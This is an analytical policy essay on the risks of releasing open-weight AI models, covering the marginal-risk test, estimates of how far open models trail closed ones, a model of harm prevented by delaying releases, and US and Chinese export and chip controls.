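Removing training data seems to have had little effect on the performance of Moonshot's model. The published model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test, close to the 66.4% of the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Reversing the removal should also be harder than removing refusals, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it never learned. Maier suggests that other developers could report the same comparison. If DeepSeek had made similar cuts to its model's training data, Moonshot's cuts would have done more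 to reduce harm.

### When each release excuses the next

Critics of the marginal-risk test object that it doesn't limit how far risk can rise over successive releases. Suppose a rule allows any model that scores at most five points above the best open model on a hacking test. Ten releases in a row could each add five points and pass, together raising the best score from 30% to 80%.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3, which was only three months old, and that looks like a large marginal risk. But it scored nearly five points lower than DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which looks like no marginal risk at all. The risk seems to disappear in the second comparison because a competitor had already published a higher-scoring model, and the next developer can use DeepSeek's model as an excuse too.

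Each release changes which models are already available. If V4.1-Flash is available, refusing to publish a weaker model doesn't take V4.1-Flash away from anyone, but it does deny lawful users another choice. Comparing a new model with those already available is therefore right for a single decision. That doesn't justify the comparison as a rule for all developers, because if they all follow it, their releases will keep moving the baseline they cite.

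A fixed ceiling on a model's capabilities, unlike a comparison with models already released, doesn't rise when a competitor publishes something. OpenAI's study included such a ceiling by also testing whether gpt-oss could reach the "High" threshold. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, with the degree of openness depending on a risk assessment and on how well the developer has demonstrated safety. But a ceiling binds only the developers who accept it, so sooner or later one of them will have to withhold a model while a rival publishes an equally dangerous one. Withholding the model then helps only to the extent that it delays the harm.

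### What a delay is worth

If an unrestricted model of equal ability will appear T months later, withholding a model prevents at most T months of the harm its release would add, unless withholding it also delays the other model's release. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with the time.

Suppose defenders can use the new model from the start and repair a share p of the remaining weaknesses each month. The monthly harm that an unrestricted copy can do then shrinks at the same rate, whenever the copy appears. A delay removes the first T months, which are the worst, and

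**Share of total harm prevented = 1 − (1 − p)^T**

Estimates of T vary with the method. Epoch AI averages the lag in its index since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on another index to when the open model's parameters became public. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete, and AISI compares their hacking ability.

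| Estimate | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, task length | 4.4 months |
| AISI, hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo on 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The two Kimi figures describe the same model. It matched a two-month-old closed model when its parameters were released, then did not change for 29 days. A lag measured on release day therefore understates how far behind attackers are on an average day.

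The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones shows no clear trend. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Epoch AI earlier estimated an average lag of three months, so by its measure the gap has, if anything, widened. But AISI found a gap of 6–10 months on hacking through most of 2025 and a narrower one since. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, puts it at 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for.

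These lags give the following results for three invented speeds of repair.

| Delay | Defenders repair 2% a month | 10% a month | 30% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4% | 19% | 51% |
| 4 months | 8% | 34% | 76% |
| 7 months | 13% | 52% | 92% |

Delaying a release by four months prevents about a third of the harm if defenders repair a tenth of the remaining weaknesses each month, but very little if they hardly use the time. The calculation leaves out the benefits that lawful users lose by waiting. It also assumes that the harm comes from weaknesses people can repair, which fits attacks on software better than fraud or engineered disease.

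The figures also apply mainly to developers of the most capable closed models. If Anthropic published the parameters of its best model, attackers would gain about three or four months. A developer that already publishes its models has a shorter lead over the next open developer, so its restraint achieves less. On Moonshot's hacking test there was no lead, because V4.1-Flash was already ahead.

### Whether withholding slows the follower

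Other developers can build on published parameters. Rio de Janeiro's city government made its own open model from Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Without Qwen, it would have needed another base or taken longer. Withholding a model can lengthen T for anyone who would have started from it.

Developers can also train their own models on a closed model's outputs, a practice called distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at writing exploits. This may be because closed models tend to refuse requests for exploits, leaving few examples to learn from. If so, safeguards on a hosted model slow the developers who copy it as well as the attackers who use it.

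K3.1 Pro is evidence that this effect may not last. Moonshot raised its score from 33% to 81% in about three months after removing the security material from training, so a trailing developer doesn't seem to need exploits from a closed model to catch up. Withholding the weights wouldn't stop distillation, since anyone with hosted access can collect a model's outputs.

Slowing the follower by even one month would be worthwhile. If repairs proceed at 10% a month, lengthening the delay from four months to five raises the share of harm prevented from 34% to 41%.

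### What defenders can do with the time

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, which Greg Brockman of OpenAI calls a "defenders window". Defenders may have more time than the published lags imply because laboratories, as Raschka points out, may reach a given level privately before they release anything.

To repair software, though, developers have to find a flaw, write a fix, release an update and get people to install it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which the open model GLM 5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published in the browser's code but had not yet sent to users. It turned these fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

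An attacker can therefore find the flaw by reading the fix, and an open model can now write the exploit. So p depends as much on distributing fixes as on finding flaws. A software company can raise p by shipping an update on the day it publishes the fix, or by keeping the fix private until the update is ready. For equipment that nobody updates, such as an old router, a delay only postpones the risk.

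### Controls on parameters, chips and users

The United States has tried to control exports of model parameters, but it exempted published ones. A January 2025 rule, often called the AI Diffusion Framework, required licences to export the parameters of the most powerful closed models. According to *The open weight paradox*, the Commerce Department said that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have exempted more closed models. The baseline in the marginal-risk test moves in a similar way.

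The exemption also gave developers a reason to publish. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that parameters trained on American-controlled hardware fell under the rule unless the developer made them public. Countries in the rule's middle tier, which faced limits on American chips, could avoid the control by turning to open models. The rule could therefore have spread parameters more widely, although it was meant to keep them secure. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so nobody can observe whether it would have had this effect.

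Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say the United States has no legal tools for regulating published parameters. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models could work because the models ran only on the company's servers. Khawam argues that export controls can still work for open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints.

Chips are the most obvious thing to restrict, because a shortage slows a developer before it has a model to publish. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese founders estimate that a shortage of computing power has put China about two years behind. But Chinese models trail by a few months, so developers have evidently made up for much of the shortage. Some may have done so by evading the restrictions. Constantin reports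 that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of training with banned Nvidia chips.

Chip controls may also encourage open releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips find it hard to serve their users while training the next model. Publishing the weights lets others run the models on their own computers, and attracts investors and staff. The controls could therefore make Chinese models both weaker and more likely to be open. The lag alone doesn't show which effect is larger, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips.

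| Control | When it acts | Whom it reaches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to publish parameters | Before publication | Developers in the country that requires it | Models from other countries |
| Limits on chip exports | Before training | Developers who need the chips | Smuggled chips and more efficient training |
| Ban on using Chinese models | After publication | Law-abiding users in the country | Attackers, and everyone abroad |

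American officials considered a ban on Chinese models in the summer of 2026. On 24 July, more than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). According to CEPA's *America's AI advantage depends on competition and compute*, the companies opposed a ban on open weights and asked lawmakers to treat distillation separately from theft. OpenAI signed a few days later. Mozilla reports that Washington decided against a ban.

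Neither a ban on use nor the narrower limits that two House committees proposed in November would have done much to prevent misuse, because attackers have no reason to obey them.

### China's draft controls

China has more power over open-weight models than any other country, because its companies make the best ones. On 3 December 2026, by Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open models and Amazon Ergo led the American ones. Without Chinese models, the best open models would have trailed the best closed ones by 177 days instead of 93. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining weaknesses each month, lengthening the delay from three months to six would raise the share of harm prevented from 27% to 47%.

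Beijing has been considering limits on releasing open-weight models. CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, cites a Reuters report that China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the discussion, which came weeks after the American order against Anthropic, to growing concern about the models' hacking abilities.

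On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

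The exemption reflects the fact that published copies can't be recalled. The licensing matters more because, if the final rules require a licence to publish a new model, Beijing could block its release before copies spread. But a simplified procedure could become a formality. The effect depends largely on which models the final list restricts and how officials use their discretion.

Observers disagree about how far Beijing will restrict open-weight models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, thinks China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but isn't doing so now. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo a security review and the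 most sensitive models stay in China.

Webster explains that Beijing has allowed open releases so far because they put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, win goodwill, and undercut American companies' high prices. He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this, since the government already monitors online life closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to prompt restrictions. If he is right, China would restrict its models to protect itself, and other countries would benefit from a longer delay without an international agreement.

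### Do American limits help Chinese developers?

Opponents of American limits on open-weight models say these would give China the lead. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed American systems and cede leadership in open ones to other countries. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* makes the displacement argument by asking whether restricting one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

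The current rankings support part of this. The best American open model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so stopping its release would not have delayed attackers who use the most capable open models. American companies would have lost a domestic alternative, which the House committees say the country needs. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, had already found that organisations around the world were widely adopting Chinese open-weight models, and warned that this might change who depends on whom for technology.

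Suppliers have also used American restrictions as a selling point. Lawfare describes three open releases as responses to the June order. Z.ai advertised borderless access to GLM-5.2, the Japanese company Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls", and Rio published its model. These examples are good evidence about marketing but weak evidence that the order led developers to build the models, since Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 well before the order.

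The claim is weaker still as an explanation of how China got ahead, because Chinese developers took the lead in open models while no American law stopped anyone from publishing parameters. The leading American companies kept their best models closed by choice, mostly because they sell access to them. A future ban could enlarge the Chinese lead. American developers can also return to open releases without a change in the law, as Amazon did with Ergo on 1 December.

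"The field" is also ambiguous and can mean commercial influence or safety. The warning is plausible for commercial influence, because customers who build on a Chinese model may stay with it. For safety, how capable a model is and when it becomes available to attackers matter more than which country it comes from. Anthropic adds that the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret for its army. Neither an American ban on publication nor an American open-weight model would address that risk.

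The case for an American limit is strongest for models well above the best open one. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on the index that Raschka uses, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Publishing a model at 368 would end the delay for everyone at once, and no Chinese developer had published anything close to it. A licence requirement that applied only above the open frontier would not affect Ergo or today's American open developers. However, each stronger Chinese release would raise the level at which the licence applied, which would bring back the moving baseline.
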